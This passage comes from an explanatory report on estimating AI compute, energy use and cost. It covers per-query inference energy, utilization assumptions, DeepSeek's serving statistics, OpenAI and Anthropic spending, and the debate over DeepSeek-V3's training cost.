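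Yang and Armour also measured the effect of batching. On a server with eight H100s, they compared seven set-ups handling one request at a time with fully loaded runs. Throughput fell by a factor of 11, while power fell by a factor of only 1.5. The operations per token were the same, so a FLOP count would not have shown any of this difference.

### What utilization to assume

Epoch AI assumes that GPUs run at 10% of their peak speed during inference, compared with 30 to 50% during training. Its main evidence is the price of hosted open models. Hosting companies compete with each other, so their prices should be close to their costs. A million tokens from Llama 3.1 405B take about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which an H100 rented for $2 an hour could perform for 22 cents at its full FP8 speed. The companies charged $3.50 on average. That implies the GPUs run at 6% of their FP8 peak, or 13% of their FP16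 peak, and somewhat more if the price includes a profit.

Energy data can be used to check compute estimates separately. Chung and colleagues report that Qwen 3 32B used 95 joules of GPU energy for an average chat answer of 627 tokens, and 2,192 joules for a reasoning answer of 7,035 tokens. A B200 can draw 1,000 watts and peaks at 2,250 trillion FLOP/s in FP16. If it drew 70% of its maximum power, the chat answer used 0.14 seconds of GPU time and the reasoning answer used 3.1 seconds.

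Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, work in the opposite direction. These Microsoft researchers start from published throughput on servers with H100s:

energy per query = data-centre overhead × server power × output tokens ÷ tokens per second

Reversing their median results gives the throughput, and from it the utilization:

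| Model and source | Implied utilization (FP16 peak) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, from token prices (Epoch AI) | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, from throughput (Oviedo and colleagues) | about 19% |
| Qwen 3 32B, chat (Chung and colleagues) | about 13% |
| Qwen 3 32B, reasoning (Chung and colleagues) | about 6% |
| DeepSeek-R1, from throughput (Oviedo and colleagues) | about 1% |

The percentages are rough because they count only output tokens and depend on the assumed power draw. For large dense models under heavy load, 10% is a reasonable guess. For long reasoning it is probably too high by a factor of about two, and for mixture-of-experts models it can be too high by much more. DeepSeek-R1 needs an eleventh as many operations per token as Llama 3.1 405B, yet Oviedo and colleagues estimate that a 300-token answer takes 0.63 watt-hours from R1 and 0.39 from Llama. Part of that gap may come from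 serving software that handled R1 poorly in early 2025. Chung and colleagues found a smaller discrepancy. A Qwen model with 3 billion active parameters out of 30 billion used 3.6 times less energy per token than the dense 32-billion-parameter one, although it had about ten times fewer active parameters.

### A chat answer, a chain of reasoning and an agent

Epoch AI's example is a 500-token answer from GPT-4o, which it assumes has 100 billion active parameters:

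2 × (100 × 10⁹) × 500 = 1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP

1 × 10¹⁴ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.1) ≈ 1 H100-second

Epoch AI chose that size towards the high end of its estimates. The calculation ignores the prompt, which is fine for a typed question. A 500-token prompt would double the FLOP but add only about a third of a second, because prefill processes the prompt's tokens in parallel and can run at roughly training's utilization, assumed here to be 30%.

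If the same model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, the FLOP count is twenty times as high, at 2 × 10¹⁵. Chip-time probably rises even more. In the Qwen measurements, 11 times as many tokens took 23 times as much energy, because the batches were smaller and each token had more earlier text to attend to. Yang and Armour found that tokens near the end of very long outputs used 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as those in the first 8,000. Many products hide the reasoning, so an estimate based only on the visible answer would miss nearly all of this compute.

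An agent, meaning a model that works through a task by calling tools, sends many queries, and each one includes everything that came before. Suppose a coding agent starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and sends 40 queries. In each query it writes 500 tokens and gets back 1,500 tokens of tool output. By the last query it has 83,000 tokens to read.

| Query | Prompt tokens processed | Tokens written | FLOP | H100-seconds |
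|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat answer | negligible | 500 | 1 × 10¹⁴ | 1 |
| Reasoning | negligible | 10,000 | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 20 or more |
| Agent task, prompts cached | 63,500 | 20,000 | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ | 80 |
| Agent task, nothing cached | 1.76 million | 20,000 | 3.6 × 10¹⁷ | 1,200 |

Caching reduces the operations by a factor of 21. A provider can't keep every user's cache in fast memory indefinitely, so if a tool takes a long time to respond, the next call may have to process the whole context again. The actual count for such a task usually lies between the two rows. The table omits attention, which would add about 56% to the cached count for the dense model with 55 layers.

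Measurements of real agents are scarce. Luo and colleagues ran their 27-billion-parameter model on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a test in which a model fixes bugs in real software. The whole server used about 2,989 kilojoules, or 830 watt-hours, per task. The agent ran alone on the server, so no other requests shared the energy used to read the parameters, and the GPUs were almost idle while the agent's commands ran. The server used 63 times as much energy per output token as it did when handling 16 chat requests per second. A commercial service would run other users' queries during the pauses, so 830 watt-hours is not a good estimate for a commercial coding agent.

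### Published figures for energy per query

Companies seldom publish operations or chip-seconds per query, but a few have published energy. Google's figure comes with the most detail. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, report that the median text prompt to the Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025:

- AI chips at work: 0.14 Wh
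- Ordinary processors and memory in the same machines: 0.06 Wh
- Machines kept idle in reserve: 0.02 Wh
- Cooling, power conversion and other data-centre overhead: 0.02 Wh

The figure covers supporting models, such as those that classify and route prompts. It leaves out training, external networks and users' own devices. When Google counted only the active AI chips in its most efficient tenth of data centres, it got 0.10 watt-hours.

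Google's researchers calculated their unusual "median" by ranking the models behind the app by average energy per prompt and taking the average of the model that served the middle prompt. They preferred a median because a few very long prompts can pull up a mean. But a median can't be multiplied by the number of prompts to get a total. If 60% of prompts went to a model averaging 0.24 watt-hours and 40% to a reasoning model averaging 3, the median would be 0.24 and the mean 1.34, more than five times as high.

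OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in June 2025 that the average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours. He didn't say what the figure covered, how long the answers were or which models he included. Mytton, in *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, welcomed the number but pointed out how much detail Altman had left out.

Epoch AI's estimate for ChatGPT is close to both. It allows 1,500 watts per H100, including the chip's share of the server and the data centre, and assumes that the chips draw 70% of that on average, so one H100-second uses 1,050 joules, or about 0.3 watt-hours. This replaced an older, widely quoted estimate of 3 watt-hours, which assumed 2,000 output tokens, older chips and servers drawing full power. In July 2026, Epoch AI's overview *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gave about 0.6 watt-hours for a 100-word prompt to a free chatbot.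 That figure includes a share of the energy used to develop the model, so the increase from 0.3 doesn't show that answers now take twice as much energy.

| Figure | Energy (Wh) | What it describes | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2025 | 0.24 | Model serving the median prompt | Chips, machines, idle reserve, data centre |
| Google, narrow count | 0.10 | The same, in the most efficient data centres | Working AI chips only |
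| OpenAI, 2025 | 0.34 | "Average" query | Not stated |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 0.3 | 500-token answer | Chips, machines, data centre |
| Ostrovsky, 2026 | 0.6 | 100-word prompt, free chatbot | Also a share of development |
| Oviedo and colleagues, 2025 | 0.31 | Median, about 300 output tokens | Chips, machines, data centre |
| Oviedo and colleagues, 2025 | 3.9 | Median, about 5,000 output tokens | Chips, machines, data centre |
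| Chung and colleagues, 2026 | 0.05 | Mean chat answer, 717 tokens | GPUs only |
| Chung and colleagues, 2026 | 1.3 | Mean reasoning answer, 6,988 tokens | GPUs only |

Differences in which equipment is counted explain a factor of about two. Google's total is 1.7 times the energy used by its active AI chips, and Luo and colleagues found that readings from the GPUs alone missed 41 to 45% of the server's energy, not counting the energy used to cool the building. Batching matters much more. Oviedo and colleagues compare two measurements of Llama 3.1 70B, adjusted to the same chips and number format. One test ran queries one at a time and got 1.01 watt-hours per query, while the other used realistic batches and got 0.04.

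The length of the answer matters about as much. Yang and Armour found that turning on reasoning multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average with the same model and questions. Images and video in the prompt also increase energy use. Chung and colleagues measured 1.1 to 5.2 times the energy per token for prompts with images and 1.3 to 15 times for prompts with video, partly because GPUs sat idle while CPUs prepared the files.

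Token counts alone aren't enough to compare models' energy use. In Yang and Armour's tests, ranking models by tokens generated put 18 to 24% of pairs in the wrong order for energy use, and two models that generated nearly the same number of tokens differed 23-fold in the energy they used. Published figures also go out of date quickly. Google says the energy used by its median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, mostly because of changes to the models.

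### From energy back to operations

Converting a published energy figure into compute reverses Epoch AI's calculation:

C ≈ joules per query ÷ watts per chip × peak FLOP/s × utilization

OpenAI's 0.34 watt-hours is 1,224 joules. At 1,050 watts per H100 and 10% utilization:

1,224 ÷ 1,050 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.1 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP

That agrees with Epoch AI's 10¹⁴ FLOP, but the agreement is weak evidence because both calculations use the same power and the same 10% utilization. If the model behind ChatGPT ran at 1% utilization, as DeepSeek-R1 seems to have done in the 2025 benchmarks, the same energy would correspond to 1.2 × 10¹³ FLOP. Chip-seconds are safer to infer than FLOP, since the 1.2 H100-seconds in this example depend on the power figure but not on utilization.

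The estimate for Google's prompt should exclude the energy used by the idle reserve, which leaves 0.22 watt-hours. That corresponds to about 7 × 10¹³ FLOP if Google's own chips are as efficient as H100s, but Google's figures don't show whether they are.

The watts per chip have to match what the energy figure covers. For a GPU-only measurement on H100s, the divisor is about 490 watts, 70% of the chip's 700-watt rating. Dividing by 1,050 watts instead would underestimate the compute by a factor of 2.1.

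Unbatched measurements cause a larger error. Luo and colleagues' model used 313 kilojoules on a competition mathematics problem and wrote about 10,500 tokens. Generating them took 5.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, but putting that energy into the formula gives 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, about 50 times too high. A high energy per token is a sign of this mistake. Unbatched tests in 2026 measured 10 to 33 joules per output token for models with 12 to 70 billion active parameters. The server that used about 30 joules per token in the mathematics test used 0.9 when handling many requests at once.

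## Estimating total inference compute and its share

A developer's total inference compute is the sum of all the queries it serves. Outsiders can't add the queries up one by one, so they start from whatever the company has disclosed, which may be tokens, chips or money:

- Tokens: FLOP = 2 × active parameters × (input tokens not read from a cache + output tokens)
- Chips: FLOP = average number of chips serving × seconds × peak FLOP/s × utilization
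- Money: chip-hours = spending on serving ÷ price of a chip-hour, and then the chip formula

The token formula is unreliable when the model's size or the share of cached tokens is unknown. The chip formula depends on a guess at utilization, and the money formula depends on guesses at both utilization and price.

### One day at DeepSeek

DeepSeek is a rare case in which an outsider can use all three. In early 2025 it published statistics for its V3 and R1 services over the 24 hours to noon on 28 February, Beijing time. The hosting company Atlas Cloud reprinted them in *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*:

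- Input tokens: 608 billion, of which 342 billion (56.3%) came from the cache
- Output tokens: 168 billion
- Servers in use: 226.75 on average and 278 at the peak, each with eight H800s

V3 and R1 both have 37 billion active parameters. The chips had to process 266 billion uncached input tokens and 168 billion output tokens:

2 × (37 × 10⁹) × (434 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.2 × 10²² FLOP

Including the cached tokens would give 5.7 × 10²², which is 79% too high. The true figure is somewhat above 3.2 × 10²² because the short formula omits attention to the stored text, which averaged 4,989 tokens for each token written.

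The average of 226.75 servers is 1,814 chips. At their FP16 peak, they could have performed:

1,814 × 86,400 s × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s ≈ 1.55 × 10²³ FLOP

Utilization was therefore about 21%. An outsider who knew only the number of chips and assumed the usual 10% for inference would have estimated about half the true compute. Benchmarks from early 2025 implied 1% for R1, which would have given an estimate about 20 times too low, so they are a poor guide to how DeepSeek ran its own model. Using the peak number of servers instead of the average adds 23% to the estimate. Counting DeepSeek's whole cluster would add more, because the company moves servers from serving to research at night.

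The front page of DeepSeek's (2025) code repository doesn't list the daily totals, but it gives each server's speed as 73,700 input tokens per second (including cached ones) or 14,800 output tokens per second. At those speeds, the day's input would occupy 95 servers and the output 131, or 226 to 227 in all. That matches the reported average, which suggests that Atlas Cloud copied the totals correctly. DeepSeek may have calculated the speeds from the totals, however, so the match is not an independent check on its figures. The split also shows that utilization was about 30% when the chips were processing prompts and 14% when they were generating answers.

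Another copy of the disclosure, *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), lists the same speeds per H800 instead of per eight-H800 server. Those per-chip speeds would imply an impossible utilization of about 240% for reading prompts. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) gives the speed per chip as 9,213 input tokens per second, or 4,026 excluding cached tokens.

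DeepSeek-V3's pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as much as 102 days of serving at that day's volume. The number of active parameters cancels out of this comparison, because training takes three times as many operations per token as inference. With the 14.8 trillion pre-training tokens in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*:

days of serving = 3 × 14.8 trillion ÷ 434 billion ≈ 102

Training took 2.788 million H800-hours and serving took 43,536 a day, so serving would use as much chip-time as training in 64 days. Matching training's operation count would take longer, because each operation took more chip-time in serving. The chips ran at about 33% of peak in training and 21% in serving.

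DeepSeek priced the day's GPU time at $2 an hour, for a total of $87,072. It also calculated that the same tokens would have earned $562,027 if it had charged R1's prices for all of them. An outsider who mistook that revenue for spending would estimate 281,000 GPU-hours, about 6.5 times the actual number. DeepSeek's actual revenue was much lower than $562,027 because its website and app are free, V3 costs less than R1, and prices fall at night.

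### OpenAI and Anthropic, from power and spending

The number of chips OpenAI runs can be estimated from the electrical power its computing uses, which it reported as 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts an H100's power use at about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment, so 1.9 gigawatts would run 1.3 million H100s. Nvidia's newer GB200 uses about 2,090 watts on the same basis but does 2.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic, so a fleet made up entirely of GB200s would equal 2.3 million H100s. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's purchases followed Nvidia's sales mix and estimates 1.74 million H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

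That is the size of the fleet on one day. OpenAI had only about 386,000 H100 equivalents a year earlier, so multiplying the year-end figure by 8,760 hours would nearly double the year's compute. With steady exponential growth, the average over 2025 was about 900,000. Epoch AI puts the division between research and development (R&D) and inference at roughly half and half that year, which gives:

450,000 × 8,760 h ≈ 3.9 billion H100-hours of serving

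The money formula gives nearly the same answer. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and half of that would buy 4.1 billion H100-hours at $2 an hour. The match is partly luck, because Epoch AI's range for what Anthropic paid in 2024, about $1.50 to $2.50 an hour, would give 3.3 to 5.4 billion hours.

At 10% utilization, 3.9 billion H100-hours is 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and at DeepSeek's 21% utilization it is 2.9 × 10²⁷. Even the lower figure is nearly three times the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for training Grok 4.

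For Anthropic, Epoch AI starts from reports of $4.5 billion in revenue and a gross margin of 40% in 2025, and infers that the remaining $2.7 billion paid for inference. At $2 per H100-hour, that would buy 1.35 billion H100-hours, or about 4.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 10% utilization. The $2.7 billion may include costs other than chips, which would make this estimate too high.

Another approach starts from the memory on AI chips, which limits how many conversations a chip can hold at once. In an October 2026 report listed under *The finances of AI*, Epoch AI estimated that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million frontier-model agents at once. This is an estimate of inference capacity, not actual use.

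### Token volumes

Google has published a series of token counts, but they cover different things:

| Date | Tokens | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026 | 32 billion a minute | Google's own models, through its programming interfaces (APIs) |
| May 2026 | over 3.2 quadrillion a month | All Google products and services |
| May 2026 | about 19 billion a minute | APIs |
| May 2026 | over 3 trillion a day | Google's internal AI developer tools |
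| First quarter of 2026 | over 16 billion a minute | Customers' direct API use |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 7 billion a minute | Customers' direct API use |
| May 2025 | about 480 trillion a month | All Google products and services |

The May figures come from *I/O 2026* (Pichai, 2026), a speech by Google's chief executive. The latest figure comes from *ಸುಂದರ್ ಪಿಚೈ ಹೊಸ ದಾಖಲೆ* (ETV Bharat, 2026), a Kannada-language news report on the company's results. The earlier quarterly figures come from *Q1 2026 earnings call* (Google, 2026) and Google's third-quarter remarks (2025).

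The counts are hard to compare because they are in different units. In May 2026, 19 billion tokens a minute was about 820 trillion a month, or a quarter of Google's total. The rest presumably came from Google's own products, such as Search, and from internal use. DeepSeek's 776 billion tokens a day in February 2025, including cached tokens, was about 23 trillion a month.

None of these counts can be converted into FLOP with any confidence. If a model with 100 billion active parameters had processed all 3.2 quadrillion tokens without caching, Google would have used 6.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a month. With an average of 20 billion active parameters and 80% of the tokens read from a cache, the total would be 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 25 times less. Pichai didn't give the models' sizes or the share of tokens that were cached.

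Cached tokens probably cause the largest distortion for agents, which resend their whole history with every step. In *h1* (2026), a study of language models that write formal mathematical proofs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.8 read more than 91% of their input tokens from a cache, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro read 55 to 70%. If two agents each read a million input tokens and write 20,000, their raw token counts are the same. But with 95% of the input cached, the chips process 70,000 tokens, and with 60% cached, they process 420,000, six times as many.

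Counts can also leave tokens out. A figure for customers' API use excludes tokens used by the company's own staff. Google's internal developer tools processed half a trillion tokens a day in March 2026 and over three trillion a day in May. Pichai didn't say whether Google's totals include hidden reasoning tokens.

Growth in tokens is a weak guide to growth in compute. Google's token total rose nearly sevenfold in the year to May 2026. Over a similar period, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold and its 8-bit computing capacity only 2.6-fold. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to serve them. More caching and smaller models probably explain part of the difference.

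### How companies divide their compute

The best-documented split of compute spending is OpenAI's for 2024. Epoch AI estimated that only about $500 million of the roughly $5 billion the company spent on R&D compute went to the final training runs of released models. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud services in total that year, which leaves about $1.8 billion for serving.

| Company and year | R&D compute | Of which final training runs | Serving | Serving's share |
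|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $0.5 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $9 billion | not known | about $7.3 billion | 45% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | not known | $2.7 billion | 40% |

The $9 billion was a projection, so the 45% is consistent with Epoch AI's "roughly evenly". In the 2024 figures, final training runs accounted for about 7% of OpenAI's compute spending.

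Epoch AI's September 2026 data doesn't include the split for 2026. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. If serving accounts for 40 to 60% of that, it will cost $20 to $30 billion, more than OpenAI spent on all its compute in 2025.

The shares for OpenAI and Anthropic are not directly comparable, because only Anthropic's figures include the compute used to run its models on the cloud services of partners such as Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic pays for that compute, but OpenAI doesn't pay for the compute Microsoft uses to sell OpenAI's models, and Epoch AI leaves it out. Epoch AI thinks it could equal up to 25% of OpenAI's own fleet. Including that much would raise OpenAI's inference share from 50% to 60%. Removing partner-hosted models from Anthropic's figures, where they are about 10% of total compute, would lower its share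 from 40% to about 33%.

None of these shares describes the world as a whole, because OpenAI used about 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and the five leading developers together probably used less than half.

### Where training ends and inference begins

Developers run models for some tasks only to support training. The largest example is generating answers during reinforcement learning, and another is generating synthetic data. A company's staff may also use its agents to write code for the next model. Whether these uses count as inference can change inference's share of total compute more than any measurement error.

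Suppose a developer divides 100 units of chip-time as follows:

- Serving customers: 40
- Agents used by its own staff: 10
- Writing answers during reinforcement learning: 15
- Generating synthetic data: 5
- Pre-training and parameter updates: 10
- Experiments that train small models: 20

| What counts as inference | Inference share |
|---|---|
| Serving customers only | 40% |
| Plus agents used by staff | 50% |
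| All running of finished or unfinished models to produce text | 70% |

All three figures describe the same chips doing the same work. A company's accounts would probably show 40%, because companies usually count spending on staff agents and synthetic data as R&D. Someone choosing chips for the developer would use the 70% figure, because generating text depends on fast memory whatever the text is for. How the work is categorized doesn't affect the developer's total electricity use.

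Inference's share of compute also depends on the unit. In the earlier reinforcement learning example, writing the answers took 20% of the operations but 64% of the chip-time, so the share will usually be lower when measured in FLOP than in GPU-hours or dollars.

Erben and colleagues count computation as training compute if it contributes directly to parameter updates, so reinforcement learning answers count and customer queries don't. Staff agents would fall outside training compute, however much they helped to design the model, but they belong in development compute. The rule is harder to apply when a developer later trains on customer conversations, because that text was generated to serve customers but then contributes to an update. Whichever way the developer classifies those operations, it should count them only once.

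### What inference does to training compute as a single number

Erben and colleagues argue that the link between training compute and performance has weakened, partly because models such as OpenAI's o1 get better results by using more compute when they answer. They still consider training compute the best measure available before a model's release.

The size of the effect depends on the task. Suppose a model solves a type of problem in 20% of attempts, and software can check the answers, as it can for formal proofs. If the attempts are independent, at least one of 16 will succeed 97% of the time. Real attempts often fail in the same way, so the gain is usually smaller. Extra attempts can also change which training method looks best, as they did in the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues.

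Adding inference compute to the training total wouldn't show whether a model made one attempt at a problem or 16. With 100 billion active parameters and 20,000 tokens per attempt, 16 attempts take 6.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than a hundred-millionth of a 10²⁵ FLOP training run. Reports therefore need to give inference compute alongside the test score, as operations, tokens or cost per problem.

*h1* reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 598 of 672 problems at an estimated $1.08 per problem, including the model's reasoning. The researchers ran the model on their own machines without recording how many tokens came from the cache, so the estimate depends on their reconstruction of that number. The published costs of a rival system in the comparison omit its prices and cache use, so readers can't tell how much of the cost difference comes from a difference in compute.

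*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes standardised measurement and reporting of the total compute used to train AI models and to run them. Aguirre, a physicist who wants governments to prevent the development of superhuman AI, also proposes legal limits on both. A single total is enough for training compute, which stops growing when training ends. Inference compute grows for as long as people use the model, so a total means little unless it covers a stated period, such as a month. Aguirre's limit on running models is partly meant to stop AI from running too quickly, and to enforce that, a regulator would need to know the FLOP/s available to each running system.

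## Converting training compute into dollars and energy

Converting training compute into money or electricity starts with chip-hours:

chip-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilization × 3,600)

A run of 10²⁵ FLOP on H100s at 35% utilization takes about 8 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs $16 million. At the chip's rated power of 700 watts, it uses 5.6 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity before overhead. An error in the utilization estimate affects both the cost and energy estimates. At 18% utilization, for example, the same run would cost $31 million. If the developer publishes its chip-hours, only the price and power remain uncertain.

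### Two ways to price a chip-hour

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, priced the final training runs of leading models in two ways. The simpler one uses what a cloud company would charge:

cost = rental price per chip-hour × chip-hours

The other suits developers that own their chips. They can reuse the chips after the run, so the method charges the run only for the value that the chips lose while it lasts, plus electricity:

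hardware cost = value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

There are 8,760 hours in a year. The 0.32 comes from assuming that chips lose value as fast as newer ones improve on them, about 28% a year. The figure is slightly above 28% because chips lose value fastest at the beginning. The starting value is the purchase price of the chip and its share of the server and network, reduced for each year the chip had been on the market.

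BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, took 1.16 million A100-hours. Cottier and colleagues found a price of $15,000 for an A100 in 2020. They multiply by 1.66 for the rest of the server and by 1.23 for the network, which gives about $30,600. If training began 18 months after buyers could get the chip, that value had fallen to $18,900:

$18,900 × (1.16 × 10⁶ ÷ 8,760) × 0.32 ≈ $800,000

This matches their estimate of $0.8 million. Their cloud estimate is $1.99 million, two and a half times as much. Across all their models, the cloud method gives about twice the amortised cost, even though they used the lower cloud prices for three-year commitments.

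They recommend the amortised method for frontier models, but the evidence from actual spending is mixed. For BLOOM, they infer from the project's grant and energy use that the final run cost about $1.2 million, which is closer to the amortised estimate than to the cloud one. For OPT-175B, Meta's training log records $2,500 an hour for 793.5 hours, a total of $1.98 million. The cloud method gave $1.5 million for that run and the amortised method gave $0.7 million. The amortised method probably underestimates the cost because it leaves out the data-centre building, maintenance staff and interest on loans.

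The two methods agree much better on growth, since a constant factor of two between them doesn't affect the growth rate. Among models published through 2023 that ranked in the top ten for compute at release, amortised cost grew 2.4 times a year and cloud cost 2.5 times. Without models trained on Google's TPUs, whose cost outsiders have to guess because Google doesn't sell them, growth was about threefold a year. Cottier and colleagues put GPT-4's final run at $40 million and projected that the largest run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

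Grok 4 is a rough check on the later part of that trend. At 40% utilization, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 350 million H100-hours, or $700 million at $2 an hour. Extending the trend from GPT-4 to July 2025 gives an amortised cost of about $300 million, or $600 million at cloud prices. The two cloud-price figures are close, but Grok 4's compute is an estimate, and its reinforcement learning probably ran at lower utilization, which would raise the cost.

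Chip-hours for other models come mostly from *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments. At the same $2 an hour:

| Model | Chip-hours | Cost | What the hours cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.84 million H100 | $62 million | Training |
| Apertus-70B, a Swiss open model | about 6 million H200 | $12 million | Training |
| gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI open model | 2.1 million H100 | $4.2 million | Training |
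| MiniMax-M1 | 258,048 H800 | $0.5 million | Reinforcement learning only |

At this pricing, Llama 3.1 405B, Apertus and DeepSeek-V3 all cost between $1.6 and $1.9 million per 10²⁴ FLOP. For a large run on chips of the H100's generation, a much higher or lower figure suggests that the cost and the compute cover different stages.

### Experiments and staff

To account for development compute, Cottier and colleagues multiplied the compute of the final run by a factor between 1.2 and 4, with a median of 2.2. They based the range on a few older projects. OPT's developers put their total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run, and BLOOM's smaller models took about 63% of that project's compute. For GPT-4, the factor raises the hardware cost from about $40 million to $90 million.

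Staff compensation, including equity, made up 29 to 49% of the development cost of the four models studied this way. Including it brings the total to 1.4 to 2 times the cost of computing alone. The estimate is rough because it assumes that a typical listed contributor spent 20% of their time on the model and that a full-time researcher cost about $330,000 a year.

More recent evidence suggests a higher ratio of development to final-run compute at the largest companies. OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024, about ten times the roughly $500 million it spent on final runs. The $5 billion covers the whole company, including research on models it had not yet released, so a ratio of ten is probably too high for any one model.

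*Olmo 3* (2025) gives an unusually full account of a smaller project at the Allen Institute for AI. Its developers kept 1,024 H100s for about 56 days, from the start of training to the evaluation of their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, which cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. This figure includes idle time and the experiments used to tune post-training, which had to be repeated for each base model because reinforcement learning theory is less developed than pre-training theory. The figure excludes the research that produced the training recipe, so it doesn't give a ratio for development as a whole. It does suggest that experiments will take a larger share as developers do more reinforcement learning.

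### The dispute over DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek priced its own model with the cloud method. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* assumes a rental price of $2 per H800-hour:

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the context length | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

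DeepSeek reported this total with a note that it excludes earlier research and test runs on architectures, algorithms and data. The note was left out in January 2025, when the figure became famous as the "$6 million" cost of a model that rivalled American ones.

In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis called the $6 million figure wrong because it omits research and the cost of owning the hardware. They compared it to treating the price of one item on a parts list as the price of the whole product. They estimated that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion to buy and $944 million to operate.

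The objection about research is right, and DeepSeek had already acknowledged it. The objection about hardware is weaker, because a rental price has to cover the owner's costs. Patel and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek and its parent company share a fleet of around 50,000 chips. Their $2.5 billion total, spread over four years, comes to $1.45 per chip-hour if the chips are always in use and $2.07 if they are busy 70% of the time. The second figure is close to the rental price DeepSeek used. The two totals are compatible because Patel and colleagues count the cost of a fleet that serves many projects for years, while DeepSeek counts the cost of using about 2,000 of its chips for two months.

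Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and had a commercial interest in the argument, but its chief executive, Amodei, accepted the number in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He wrote that Anthropic had spent "a few $10M's" on training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that DeepSeek's total spending was not vastly different from that of American laboratories. He was arguing for stricter limits on chip sales to China, so he had reason to stress how many chips DeepSeek had. He also noted that outsiders can verify the size of DeepSeek's model but not the number of tokens used to train it.

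If the token count is right, the reported GPU-hours look plausible. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* found no evidence of underreporting and judged the reported cost, if anything, high for such a model. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses a general formula to estimate 2.5 million GPU-hours, about 10% below DeepSeek's figure, but a cost of only $2.9 million. Most of the difference in cost comes from its implied price of $1.16 per GPU-hour, compared with DeepSeek's $2.

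Casper and colleagues object to leaving out the teacher model, but they still exclude staff, operations and hardware purchases from development. Even their broad count would therefore omit most of SemiAnalysis's $2.5 billion.

DeepSeek's figure of $294,000 for training R1 caused the same confusion. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explains that this comes on top of the roughly $6 million for the base model. Epoch AI had estimated about $1 million for the R1 stage alone. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* set the $294,000 beside a remark by OpenAI's Sam Altman that training foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million, which compares a late stage of one model's training with the full training of others.

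| What the figure covers | Cost |
|---|---|
| R1's added training | $0.3 million |
| V3's final run, all stages | $5.6 million |
| V3 and R1 together | $5.9 million |
| V3's development compute, at 1.2 to 4 times the final run | $6.7–22 million |
| V3's development compute, at OpenAI's factor of ten | $56 million |
| Buying the whole fleet of servers | $1.6 billion |

DeepSeek has not published its development compute, so both development rows borrow ratios from other companies.

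### Energy

The electricity for a training run is:

energy = chips × rated power × hours × server overhead × facility overhead

Server overhead covers the processors, fans and network equipment around the chips. Epoch AI uses a multiplier of 1.82, because an Nvidia server with eight H100s is rated at 10.2 kilowatts and the chips account for 5.6. Facility overhead covers cooling and losses in power distribution. Epoch AI uses a multiplier of 1.08 for 2025, based on Google's data centres.

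For Llama 3.1 405B and its 30.84 million H100-hours:

- Chips alone: 30.84 million × 0.7 kW ≈ 21.6 GWh
- With server overhead: 21.6 × 1.82 ≈ 39.3 GWh
- With both overheads: 39.3 × 1.08 ≈ 42 GWh

This estimate is too high because servers seldom draw their full rated power. Cottier and colleagues estimate from manufacturers' documents and published measurements that servers with GPUs draw 75% of it on average, which lowers the result to about 32 GWh. They use 43% for Google's TPUs, so applying the GPU figure to a TPU run would overstate its energy by a factor of 1.7.

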